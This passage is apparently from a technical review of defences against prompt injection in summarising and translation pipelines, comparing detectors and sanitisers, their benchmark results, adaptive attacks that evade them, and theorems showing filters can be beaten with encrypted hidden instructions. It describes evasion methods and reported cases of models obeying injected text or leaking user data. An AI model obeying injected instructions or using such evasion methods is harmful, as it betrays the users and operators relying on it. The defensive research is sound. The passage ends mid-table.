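None of the five detectors resisted both kinds of change well. These figures measure only how often the detectors failed, because Hackett and colleagues did not measure whether a model would still have obeyed the altered text. Normalising the Unicode before the check should undo some of the character changes.

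Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight agent defences of several kinds in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Adaptive attacks got past all eight, with success rates above 50% against each.

Independent adaptive tests of detectors introduced in 2026 are hard to find. The outside tests of Attention Tracker described above used either fixed payloads or payloads adapted to the main model but not to the detector. Some designers have attacked their own detectors. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports on a probe that reads one layer of a model. At a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, the probe caught every ordinary injection but only 47.5% of those optimised against it. The same optimisation lowered a separate text classifier's detection rate only slightly, from 62.5% to 60%. Using both would therefore help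 against an attacker who prepares for only one.

Qin and colleagues attacked BASIS with full access to its scores. In the worst case, 24% of the attacks got past the detector and succeeded, compared with 0.6% of ordinary payloads. In their three other adaptive tests, no attack both got past BASIS and succeeded. Each test used only 50 payloads, and the task was judging the sentiment of a text, so the results may not apply to summarising or translating.

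### The case for using detectors anyway

Detectors take little compute, and text classifiers require no change to the main model. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a "useful—but limited" part of a defence because they stop some unsophisticated attempts. This is reasonable, since most of the malicious injections Google found on the public web were simple.

Even against simple attacks, the benefit depends on the detector. In the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the success rate of fixed payloads from 30% to zero, while Model Armor reduced it only to 28%. Detectors can also slow an attacker who adapts. When the attacker's search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 without a detector to 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard.

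Those extra attempts give the operator more chances to notice an attack, if the pipeline records blocked documents and someone can tell real attacks from false alarms. A cluster of similar flagged documents from one sender is easier to spot than a single one. However, the operator won't see the failed attempts of a job candidate who practises on a copy of the pipeline and then submits one polished CV.

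## Sanitisers that remove injected instructions and keep the rest

When an operator can't reject a document that contains a payload, a sanitiser can remove the payload and pass on the rest. Fixed rules can remove hidden text based on its formatting alone. When the payload is visible, the sanitiser has to work out which sentences an attacker planted, and every mistake either leaves part of the payload in place or deletes text the reader needs.

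### Instructions that belong in the document

Suppose a pipeline translates a short recipe for a cake, and someone has added a sentence asking AI tools to call the cake the best on the web. The table compares two rules for cleaning the recipe.

| Sentence | Delete every command | Delete only instructions to AI |
|---|---|---|
| This apple cake is my aunt's recipe. | Kept | Kept |
| Heat the oven to 180°C. | Deleted | Kept |
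| Peel four apples and slice them thinly. | Deleted | Kept |
| The batter will look too runny. | Kept | Kept |
| Bake the cake for 50 minutes. | Deleted | Kept |
| It keeps for three days. | Kept | Kept |
| (The request to AI tools) | Deleted | Deleted |

Both rules remove the payload, but the first also removes the apples, oven temperature and baking time from the recipe before it reaches the model. The translation therefore lacks them, and a summary would too.

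Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, tested an early version of their sanitiser on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks for agents with tools. This version stopped every attack by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, but it also deleted harmless instructions that the agents needed, such as those in an email listing things to do that week. The researchers then gave the sanitiser the user's task as well as the text, so that it could tell which instructions mattered.

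*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to remove only instructions meant for a model. In one of its training examples, an email tells a man called John to post an application and make a payment, and also contains a note telling an email assistant to forward bank statements. Only the note counts as an instruction to remove. The right-hand column of the table follows the same principle. This principle works less well for a sentence such as "reply in German", which could be meant for a person or a model.

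### Asking a general-purpose model to find the payload

The simplest sanitisers use an existing language model. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts a second model to check whether a text contains an injection and, if so, to copy it out. Ordinary code then finds the copied words in the text and deletes them. The model may change a space or a comma when copying, so the code matches the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them.

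Such a loose pattern could delete ordinary text along with the injection. If the copied passage begins with a common word such as "please", the match could start at an earlier "please" and include all the text between the two. Shi and colleagues measured how often the model misjudged a text, but not how much ordinary text the deletion removed.

PromptArmor was tested on AgentDojo with an agent built on GPT-4.1 and four kinds of fixed payload. An attacker's goal counted as reached if any of the four kinds achieved it.

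| Model that looks for injections | Clean texts flagged | Injected texts missed | Attacks that succeed | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 76.4% |

More than half of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 when it worked as the agent, but it detected nearly all of them when its only job was to look for them. The older GPT-3.5 did not recognise the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of the injected texts until the researchers added a definition. Very small models also did badly. Qwen3-0.6B wrongly flagged 63% of clean texts, and when it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of the injected ones. The larger Qwen3-32B made almost no errors either way.

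In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) also use a general-purpose model, but have it return a cleaned version of the whole text. They call it a firewall because it sits between an agent and its tools. The model receives the user's task, the agent's request to the tool and the tool's result, and passes on only what it classifies as safe.

With an agent built on GPT-4o, the firewall cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 57.7% to 0.0%. Without an attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. Both completion figures have margins of error of more than 5 points, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger. A second firewall removes unnecessary private data from the agent's requests to tools. Using both firewalls kept attack success at zero but lowered task completion to 58.4%.

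On Agent Security Bench, another set of tests for agents, the first firewall cut attack success from 68.8% to 16.3%, and ordinary task completion fell from 72.8% to 64.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to the benchmark counting any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless.

An older idea is to have a model paraphrase the whole text, in the hope that the injected instruction will no longer work. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, found that few attacks succeeded after paraphrasing, and the main model usually still did the user's task. But when they inspected the paraphrases, they found that the paraphrasing model had carried out the injected task itself in 82.7% of cases. The test recorded no attack in these cases because the main model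 never saw the instruction. In a summarising pipeline, the attacker's chosen text could then reach the main model as part of the document.

### Training a smaller model to clean text

Wang and colleagues developed the sanitiser DataFilter by training Llama 3.1 8B to copy a text without its injected instructions. They used about 19,000 public examples, each containing a task and a text to work on. They kept a clean copy of each example and made three more with simulated attacks, so that the model learned both to remove injected instructions and to leave clean text alone.

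Early versions of the model had trouble copying the text that remained after they deleted a payload. They sometimes continued it with material of their own or repeated it endlessly. The researchers added training texts that broke off abruptly, to teach the model not to complete them, and a special token to mark the end of the output. An operator who uses such a model to filter text for translation should still check for invented sentences, because the translation software could not distinguish them from the original.

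Wang and colleagues averaged attack success over three benchmarks, using the most successful attack in each. DataFilter cut the average from over 40% to about 2% and reduced utility by about 1%. With the researchers' own reconstruction of PromptArmor, an average of 5.9% of attacks succeeded and utility fell by 4.1%. The benchmarks cover agents and general instruction-following, and there are no separate results for summarising or translating. The researchers left out payloads optimised token by token because these are harder to produce against commercial models.

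CommandSans, by contrast, only deletes text and writes none. A small model with 279 million parameters labels each token as part of an instruction to AI or not, and the software then deletes the tokens labelled as instructions. Das and colleagues chose a model too simple to follow instructions, so that a payload could not control it. They trained it on 4,000 harmless examples that GPT-4 had labelled. For a second version, CommandSans*, they added 5,431 artificial texts containing attacks.

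Das and colleagues tested CommandSans on summarising. They used BIPIA, a public set of attacks hidden in emails, tables, code and news articles. When GPT-4o summarised the news articles, 61.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 3.5% with CommandSans and 9.5% with CommandSans*. A recent detector did not help on the same articles, with 63.0% of attacks succeeding.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's main model, CommandSans cut attack success from 34.7% to 5.8%, and CommandSans* cut it to 3.5%. The agent completed at least as many ordinary tasks as before. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CommandSans cut attack success from 16.0% to 2.5%, but ordinary task completion fell from 79.4% to 68.0%.

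Das and colleagues did not report how good the news summaries were after cleaning. On a different benchmark of 992 texts, they compared the cleaned texts with the originals. Overlap in wording was 0.95 out of 1, but the exact-match score was 0.82, which suggests that almost one text in five differed from its original in some way. Losing a word usually does little harm to a summary, but losing a "not" could reverse the meaning of a clause in a translated contract.

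CommandSans barely reduced the attack success rate on questions about computer code, from 35.5% to 35.0%, because it removed the attackers' instructions but left their malicious code in place. A false date or amount in an invoice would probably also get through, because it is not an instruction.

### Finding text that acts like an instruction

Instead of judging the wording of a text, a sanitiser can measure how the text affects a model. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, tell a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to do whatever the document tells it to do, and let it produce a single token. If the document contains an instruction, the model should pay a great deal of attention to it. The software takes the weight that each attention head puts on a given document token, averages the weights within each layer of the model, and keeps the highest average. With H heads per layer, the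 score of token k is:

score(k) = the largest value, over all layers, of (w₁ + … + w_H) / H

Here w₁ to w_H are the weights that the heads in one layer put on token k. Taking the largest value matters because only some layers react strongly to instructions, and averaging over all layers would weaken their signal.

An injected instruction is usually a run of neighbouring tokens, so the sanitiser smooths the scores along the text, finds the peaks and joins those that are close together. It then deletes the group with the highest score if that score is above a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case there are several payloads. This makes the attacker's task difficult because a payload that commands the model more strongly is also easier to detect.

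Geng and colleagues tested this on long documents, including 100 government reports and 100 sets of news articles that Llama 3.1 8B had to summarise. Most payloads were meant to make the summary begin with an answer the attacker had chosen. The table shows attack success rates for ordinary payloads and for payloads optimised with access to the model's internals.

| Sanitiser | Reports: ordinary | Reports: optimised | News: ordinary | News: optimised |
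|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 44% | 100% | 75% | 99% |
| DataFilter | 30% | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| PISanitizer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PromptArmor and DataFilter did far worse here than on AgentDojo. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because general-purpose models struggle to find a short payload in a long text, and because DataFilter was trained on shorter texts. They wrote their own version of PromptArmor, using GPT-4o, because no public code existed.

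The average overlap between the summaries and reference summaries was 0.34 for clean reports and 0.28 for clean news. PISanitizer did not change these scores, while DataFilter lowered them to 0.31 and 0.27. Across six kinds of clean document, PISanitizer deleted less than one token per document on average. When a document contained a payload, PISanitizer removed about 90% of the payload's tokens, and about a fifth of what it deleted was ordinary text. Cleaning took around 1.8 seconds per document.

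PromptLocate, another 2025 design, runs a detector and then searches flagged text piece by piece. It also stopped all the attacks on summaries, but lowered the overlap for clean documents to 0.29 and 0.23. It took more than ten minutes per document.

PISanitizer's results are the most direct evidence on summarising, but they cover only attacks that take over the whole answer, so they provide little evidence about payloads that slant one sentence. The choice of summariser also affects how often attacks succeed. With GPT-5 in place of Llama, at most 1% of the ordinary payloads succeeded against summaries, even without a sanitiser.

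Datta and colleagues built SONAR, which compares sentences with the user's instruction. It uses a model trained for *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence supports another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. For each sentence S in the document and the user's instruction I, SONAR calculates:

fit = P(I entails S) − P(I contradicts S)

suspicion = z(P(S contradicts I)) + z(−fit)

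P is the probability that the inference model assigns, and z is the number of standard deviations by which a sentence's value differs from the document's average. SONAR flags a sentence if its suspicion is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. So a contradiction probability of 0.20, which a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss, can stand out in a technical manual where the other sentences have values near 0.02. SONAR also flags any sentence if the inference model gives it at least a 50% probability of being a command.

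Next, SONAR looks for the rest of the payload. It adds neighbouring sentences that fit the user's instruction poorly. It also builds a graph that links adjacent sentences when one strongly supports the other, and adds sentences within two links of a flagged one. When the researchers skipped this stage, the success rate of one common kind of payload rose from 1.4% to 25.5%.

With SONAR, at most 1.9% of attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instruction-following tasks. The average success rate was 4.75% on four BIPIA tasks, one of which was summarising.

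SONAR always deletes at least one sentence, even from a clean text. As a result, the share of clean AlpacaFarm tasks that each of five models carried out fell by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. That drop understates the loss of content, because the score measured whether the model did the user's task, not whether its answer was correct. The clean texts averaged only 2.2 sentences, so a single deletion could remove almost half of one.

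### Keeping only the relevant passages

A sanitiser can also ignore the payload and look for the text the user needs. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, split a document into passages of at least 50 characters and look for the set of passages with the highest value of:

MI(query, kept text) − α · Var(kept text)

MI is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. MINE estimates it from embeddings, which here represent the meaning of the query and of each passage. Let s be the similarity between the query's embedding and the average embedding of the kept passages, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. Then:

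MI = −½ ln(1 − s²)

This term grows as the kept text gets closer to the query. Var, the variance, is the average squared distance between each kept passage and their average. It is high when the passages are about different subjects, as they would be if a payload were among them. The constant α sets how heavily the variance counts against a set of passages, and was 0.4 in the tests.

Suppose someone asks a cookery website how to bake an apple cake. To use invented figures, a set of relevant passages might have a similarity of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2, for a total of 0.51 − 0.08 = 0.43. Adding an unrelated payload might lower the similarity to 0.7 and raise the variance to 0.4, reducing the total to 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.18. MINE would therefore select the set without the payload.

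A document with n passages has 2ⁿ possible sets of passages, too many to check one by one. MINE therefore gives each passage a weight and adjusts the weights in 20 small steps to raise the total. It then keeps the 5 highest-weighted passages from a short text, or 40 from a long one, and puts the most relevant first.

In one test on short texts, adding the variance term cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.0% to 0.5% and raised the share of questions the model answered correctly from 79.5% to 84.3%.

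Phan and colleagues tested MINE on long texts using 694 documents with an average of 4,032 words, three open models and five kinds of fixed payload. In every combination, at most 3.31% of attacks succeeded and the model answered at least 79% of questions correctly. On clean short texts, MINE lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B only from 92.5% to 92.2%. On InjecAgent, attack success with MINE was 0.1% for one model and 2.1% for another.

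The long documents suit this method unusually well because each question has its answer in a single sentence, and the researchers had a language model write the surrounding text without mentioning the answer. MINE can discard most of such a document and lose almost nothing needed to answer the question.

### Low scores and weak tests

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that a simple defence can reach scores like the firewall's 0% because the public benchmarks for agents are too easy, so they do not take the 0% as proof that the firewall is secure. They found weak attacks, misleading measures of success and programming errors in the benchmarks, and corrected some of these. They also propose a stronger test that starts with existing payloads and, if those fail, has a language model revise them in response to the defence.

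Adaptive tests of the other sanitisers support this concern.

| Sanitiser | Attacker | Success without sanitiser | Success with sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | Program that evolves payload templates | 37% | 0.3% |
| PromptArmor | Search by a language model | 100% | 93% |
| DataFilter | Payloads written by hand | 16% | 0% |
| DataFilter | Search by a language model | 100% | 83% |
| CommandSans | Human experts | 34% | 3% |
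| PISanitizer | Six hand-designed or optimised attacks | 35–82% | 0–4% |
| MINE, short texts | Payloads designed around its method | 90% | 5% |
| MINE, long texts | Payloads designed around its method | 99% | 23% |

The PromptArmor and DataFilter figures come from AgentDojo, the CommandSans figures from an email agent, and the PISanitizer and MINE figures from question answering.

Two research groups tested separate versions of PromptArmor and measured attack success rates of 0.3% and 93%, but most of the gap probably reflects the strength of the attackers. Nasr and colleagues used the same language-model search in their study of 12 defences. It assumes that the attacker knows the system and its defences, which Wang and colleagues consider unrealistic but useful as a worst case. Giving the sanitiser the user's task protects harmless instructions, but it also lets an attacker disguise an injection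 as part of that task. Some of the payloads that got past DataFilter posed as a necessary step in the user's task.

In the CommandSans study, the experts had the source code and could see which parts of their emails the sanitiser removed. The agent had to summarise emails about a bank, and the experts tried to make it send messages. They found only two methods that worked. One changed how key words were written, and CommandSans* withstood all the examples of this that they had found. The other presented the instruction as a rule that applied to someone else. Only 1 of 360 submissions succeeded that way, but Das and colleagues accept this weakness as a limit of any sanitiser that looks for instructions.

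Against MINE, 23.20% of attacks on long texts succeeded, and the model answered only 65.13% of questions correctly. Two competing defences let fewer attacks through, but the model answered at most 23% of questions correctly with them.

Datta and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks on SONAR, and none succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. Under one of them, however, the model completed only about two thirds of the users' tasks, which could be enough for an attacker who only wants to spoil a summary.

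None of the published tests described here evaluates CommandSans, PISanitizer, SONAR or MINE against the language-model search, so the low figures for these four tools don't show that they are stronger than DataFilter.

### Which designs can preserve a whole text

MINE is designed for narrow questions. A request to summarise or translate a document names no subject, so MINE has little basis for ranking passages. If passages averaged 20 words, the 40 that MINE keeps would contain about 800 of the 4,032 words in its test documents. A translation of those passages would omit four fifths of the text and present the rest in the wrong order.

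The cake recipe shows how the other designs differ. Nobody ran this test, so the table gives each design's likely result, inferred from how the design works.

| Design | What it does to the text | Likely effect on the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | Deletes what a model copies out as injected | Keeps the steps, if the model recognises them as harmless |
| Firewall and DataFilter | Write the text out again | May drop or alter a step |
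| CommandSans | Deletes tokens labelled as instructions to AI | Keeps the steps, perhaps with a word missing |
| PISanitizer | Deletes the passages that attract most attention | May delete steps as well as the payload |
| SONAR | Deletes flagged sentences and related ones | Deletes nearly everything |
| MINE | Keeps and reorders a few passages | Keeps everything, including the payload, perhaps out of order |
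| Paraphrasing | Rewrites every sentence | Keeps the steps in different words, unless the model obeys the payload |

SONAR does badly because it flags commands regardless of whom they address. Its published algorithm also deletes everything from the first flagged sentence to the last. In the recipe, that would remove everything from heating the oven to the payload, leaving only the sentence about the aunt. MINE has the opposite problem and would delete nothing, because it keeps five passages and the recipe has only about four once MINE has merged the short sentences.

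PISanitizer's effect on legitimate instructions is harder to predict. Geng and colleagues assume that a document generally contains no instructions, which is reasonable for government reports and news. In a recipe or a form, a model told to obey the text may pay as much attention to the legitimate steps as to the payload. The threshold might stop PISanitizer from removing those steps, but the tests on reports and news do not show whether it does.

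For translation, a sanitiser that only deletes text is easier to check than one that rewrites it. The operator's software can compare the text before and after cleaning and show a reviewer exactly what was removed. If a model rewrites the document, any name or number may have changed. Rewriting also takes longer as the document grows, because the model has to produce every word.

CommandSans's aim best suits documents full of instructions to people, and it performed well on news summaries. PISanitizer has stronger evidence for long reports. The tests described here include no separate results for translation, so an operator would have to test that, preferably on forms, manuals and recipes as well as news.

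Some documents, such as guides to using chatbots, contain instructions to AI that belong there. A sanitiser that removed every instruction to AI would delete passages the reader needs. For these documents, the pipeline has to leave the instructions in and rely on the main model to translate them without obeying them.

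## Whether a filter could ever be complete

Every filter tested so far misses some payloads, and better engineering could reduce the number. Some researchers have asked whether any filter could catch them all. They have proved limits on what filters can catch, but some of the proofs' assumptions do not hold in a pipeline that summarises or translates.

### Text that the model can decode and the filter can't

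Operators want filters to be cheap to run, so a filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects. If a payload takes a lot of computation to decipher, the filter may miss it while the main model deciphers and follows it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this idea.

The theorem applies to any supply of harmless texts too varied for anyone to list in full. An attacker can generate texts that look the same but contain hidden instructions, and there is some language model that will obey them. No filter that runs significantly faster than that model can reliably tell the two kinds of text apart.

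"Significantly faster" here means that if the model needs about t steps, the filter needs fewer than about t^ε, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model needed a million steps, the theorem would rule out filters limited to well under a thousand steps, but not a filter that was only three times faster than the model.

The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a message that the sender can lock quickly but that takes everyone else a long time to open, even with many computers working in parallel. The sender multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The sender then picks a number r and computes the key:

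key = r^(2^t) mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who doesn't know p and q has to start with r and square the latest result and take the remainder, t times in total. The sender can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after dividing by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, let p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5, so that n = 33. Repeated squaring modulo 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the key is 4. The sender instead divides 2^5 = 32 by 2 × 10 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 12, and computes 2^12 = 4,096. Dividing this by 33 also leaves a remainder of 4. The shortcut saves nothing with such small numbers, but if n has 600 digits and t is a billion, the sender needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs a billion.

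In the proof, the attacker encrypts an instruction with this key. Text-generating software uses random numbers to choose between likely next words, and the attacker replaces those numbers with the encrypted instruction. Encrypted data looks random, so the text reads like any other. The model in the proof recovers the encrypted instruction from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't even detect that the text contains one.

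### What the theorem leaves open

Ball and colleagues had to design a model that looks for such puzzles, and they accept that its behaviour is contrived. An ordinary summariser would just summarise the innocent-looking text. They argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses before, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in which attackers stole over $60 million, but one example chosen with hindsight does not show how often this happens.

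The theorem is about users who want harmful answers, but its logic applies equally to documents, since the harmless texts could be CVs. It covers only filters that cannot inspect the main model while they run. Attention Tracker and BASIS read the model's internal activity, so the theorem does not apply to them, but their test results do not guarantee that they catch every injection.

Two extensions cover stronger filters. The first shows that no practical filter, however powerful, can detect the hidden instructions if the attacker and the model share a secret key. The second shows the same when the model has a private key and the attacker knows the matching public one. An honestly trained summariser has no such key, but the danger is greater for an operator who downloads a model from an untrusted source, because someone may have tampered with it to add one.

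Ball and colleagues also extend the result to sanitisers, which edit the text. This extension requires a *watermark* (a hidden statistical pattern in generated text) that survives the sanitiser's edits. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build a watermark that is fully proven to survive them, so the case against a complete sanitiser is weaker than the case against a complete detector.

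In an earlier paper, *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue from Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour falls within a permitted set. A document can contain instructions in the form of a program, so no filter can judge every such document correctly. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and read texts of limited length, but they point to malware detection as evidence that the task is still hard in practice.

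Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on filtering a model's output. If the reader might know a secret code, any harmless answer could encode a forbidden one, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing. This limit matters when the user is the attacker. A recruiter has no secret code, and a candidate who injects a prompt gains nothing from a rating the recruiter can't read. Glukhov and colleagues state that their proof does not show that input filtering is impossible.

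### Whether the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 weaken the theorem

The puzzle in the proof is secure only if outsiders can't *factor* n, which means finding p and q. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the same difficulty. In 2026 Scientific American reported the factoring of RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 digits. Thomé, who helped to factor the 250-digit RSA-250, called this "certainly feasible" and estimated that it needed about three times as much computation as RSA-250. An attacker can choose a larger n as factoring improves.

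Other discoveries are harder to assess because the details are secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods. The US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to newer methods three days earlier, and experts disagree about what its wording implies:

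- Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the discoveries affect a group of methods called 256-bit elliptic curves, and that RSA might be safe for now.
- Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, thinks the wording does not settle the matter, because the agency's older guidance already preferred the same alternatives.
- Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too, in a post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

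Even a practical attack on RSA might not help a filter. Each document could contain a new n, which the filter would have to factor within the short time allowed for a check, so only a very fast attack would work.

If such a method appeared, cryptographers could turn to time-lock puzzles based on lattices, a different area of mathematics. Anthropic published a new attack on some lattice methods on 30 November. Goldwasser, who co-wrote the theorem and co-founded an encryption company, writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need an enormously powerful quantum computer and does not weaken methods based on unstructured lattices.

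*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that the hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, turned out to be false in October. Ball and colleagues did not assume it, so on the public evidence their theorem stands, with some doubt about the RSA-based puzzle until the companies publish more.

### The same gap in commercial systems

Attackers can exploit the gap between filter and model without advanced cryptography. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with jailbreaks on four commercial chat services. The one filtering model that caught all the attacks took about 70 times as long as fast classifiers.

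Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, describes a case from August 2026 in which researchers got encrypted instructions past the safeguards of two AI assistants, Grok and Gemini. An ordinary request to summarise a web page could cause Grok to leak the user's name, approximate location and conversation history. Gemini produced content it would normally refuse to write.

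### The same words in different documents

A second problem, which more computing power would not solve, is that a sentence's words do not determine whether it is an injection. For example, "Leave out section 4" could be an editor's note to a colleague or an injection aimed at summarising software.

| Where the sentence appears | Who wrote it, and for whom | What the pipeline should do |
|---|---|---|
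| The operator's request for a summary | The operator, for the model | Obey it |
| A note in a draft contract | A lawyer, for a colleague | Translate it |
| A supplier's inspection report | The supplier, for any AI that reads it | Ignore it and summarise section 4 |
| A court ruling about that report | A judge, quoting the supplier | Keep it as evidence |

A filter that receives only the sentence must classify it the same way every time, so it will be wrong in at least one of these cases, however capable it is. Munirathinam notes, for example, that trained classifiers wrongly flag a substantial share of legitimate questions about prompt injection.

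The operator can give the filter more to work with, such as the surrounding text and the user's task, as DataFilter's designers did. But a document's text isn't proof of who wrote it, because a payload can be falsely attributed to someone in authority. The pipeline has to supply that information, for instance from its record of who uploaded the file.

Models can be trained to give some sources more authority than others. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), by the software company Red Hat, argues that this training fixes the ranking in advance, when an application's designers should decide how far to trust each source. It reports that the training improved results by 10–63%, depending on the test, but that the best result was only about 95%.

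Summarising and translating are easier in this respect than an agent's work, because the software never needs to obey the text it processes. An agent may have to act on a to-do list in an email, so it needs to distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should not. The operator of a summariser or translator can tell the model not to follow instructions in any document. This does not make filtering easier, because the lawyer's note and the judge's quotation still have to reach the model intact.

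### Slanted documents that contain no instructions

Suppose a company that buys ladders uses a pipeline to summarise a supplier's 40-sentence safety report in three sentences. The supplier had to recall one ladder model and would prefer the buyer not to notice. The table shows three ways to hide the recall.

| What the supplier does | Instruction to remove | Likely summary after perfect removal |
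|---|---|---|
| Asks AI tools not to mention the recall | Yes | Mentions the recall |
| States falsely that there was no recall | None | Repeats the false statement |
| Writes 39 true sentences of praise and one about the recall | None | May leave out the recall |

An instruction remover can help only in the first case. In the others, every sentence is the kind of statement the buyer wants summarised. To catch the false statement, the software would need another source of information about the recall, such as a public register. A more powerful filter that checks only the document would still lack that information.

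In the last case, checking each sentence against a register would not help either, because every sentence is true. Glukhov and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with outputs, in which someone combines individually acceptable pieces into something harmful, so a filter that checks one piece at a time would not block any of them.

Material without instructions is common, and most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in CVs was of this kind. Whether such material counts as prompt injection depends on how it works. The supplier's false statement does not count under the definition used here, because the model follows no instruction. A careful human assistant who trusted the report would also have repeated the false statement.

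Some statements are harder to classify. A fake verdict like the one in Pandey and Bhujang's security logs can consist entirely of statements, but it counts as prompt injection because it makes the model mistake an outsider's words for the system's own. A filter that looks only for commands could miss it.

Hidden text is easier to deal with, whether or not it contains an instruction, because software can find it without judging whether it is true.

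A translator should translate the supplier's false statement accurately, so this problem mainly affects summaries. A summariser can reduce the harm by naming the source of each claim. "The supplier states that there was no recall" is accurate even though the statement is false, and it gives the buyer a reason to check. Naming sources does not help if the summary leaves out the recall entirely.

### A filter as capable as the main model

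An operator could close the gap in computing power by using an equally capable model as the filter. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter, if it existed and could be trusted, could also do the main model's work. Red Hat adds that the same trick may fool both models, and that the filter would make every request slower and more expensive.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because how easily a model is diverted can depend on the job it is doing. GPT-4.1, for example, was much better at spotting injections for PromptArmor than at resisting them as an agent. Red Hat's worry about shared weaknesses has more support, since PromptArmor failed against a stronger attacker.

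How much computation a filter adds depends on the task. If a model summarises a 10,000-token contract in 300 tokens, an equally capable filter has to read the same 10,000 tokens, which roughly doubles the computation. A translation is about as long as the original and takes much more computation to write than a summary, so the filter adds proportionally less. Filters that reason at length before answering add more in both cases. That delay is too long for a chat service but often acceptable in a pipeline that processes contracts overnight.

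### Narrow tasks with restricted inputs

Glukhov and colleagues also suggest letting the model receive only inputs from a list approved in advance. The operator could then check every possible input, but the model would be much less useful. Red Hat describes a more flexible version for agents, in which one model converts the untrusted text into data of fixed types, such as numbers or choices from a list, and a second model receives only that data.

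For example, a recruiter might need only three facts from each CV: years of experience from 0 to 50, one of five levels of education, and whether the candidate has a driving licence. There are 51 × 5 × 2 = 510 possible records. No payload can reach the second model in one of these records, because the record has no field for free text. The theorem does not apply to them, because it requires texts too varied to list.

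The first model still reads the whole CV, so a payload could make it report 20 years of experience instead of two. Red Hat also warns that the second model may perform worse because the conversion discards context. The method is useless for translation because a translator must be able to reproduce any sentence, so nobody can list the permitted ones in advance.

### Worst cases and ordinary attacks

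A proof that some payload will always get through does not show how often real attackers will find one. No program can recognise all malware, but companies still use antivirus software because it stops a lot. Red Hat compares prompt filters to web application firewalls, which block known attacks on websites but do not repair the weaknesses those attacks exploit.

Current filters also fail well short of the theoretical limit. The adaptive attacks that defeated published detectors used persuasive or reworded text, which a better filter of the same size might recognise. The theorem therefore rarely explains why a particular payload got through.

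In a more ordinary test, Munirathinam used a language model to help produce 50 business documents, 30 of them with reworded payloads, and did not use them to develop the filter. His detector for changes in writing style had a perfect score on his earlier artificial test but caught none of the new payloads. That detector, his phrase patterns and his synonym detector together caught 22 of the 30. They also flagged about 2 of the 20 clean documents, so an operator who installed them to stop ordinary attacks would need someone to review a lot of harmless business mail.

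## Combining filters with limits on what the pipeline can do

Because every filter misses some payloads, an operator may run several. In *DefenseComposer* (November 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues tested 13 defences in 66 configurations: no defence, each defence alone, and ordered combinations of two to four. Most of their 26,222 runs used an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash to do AgentDojo's simulated office tasks.

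The table compares two of the combinations. The pair put delimiters around outside text and restricted which tools the agent could use. The four-defence stack marked outside text with spotlighting, cleaned it with PromptArmor and CommandSans, and checked every tool call the agent proposed. For the last two rows, the researchers wrote payloads to attack each complete combination, knowing its defences and their order.

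| | No defence | Pair | Four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
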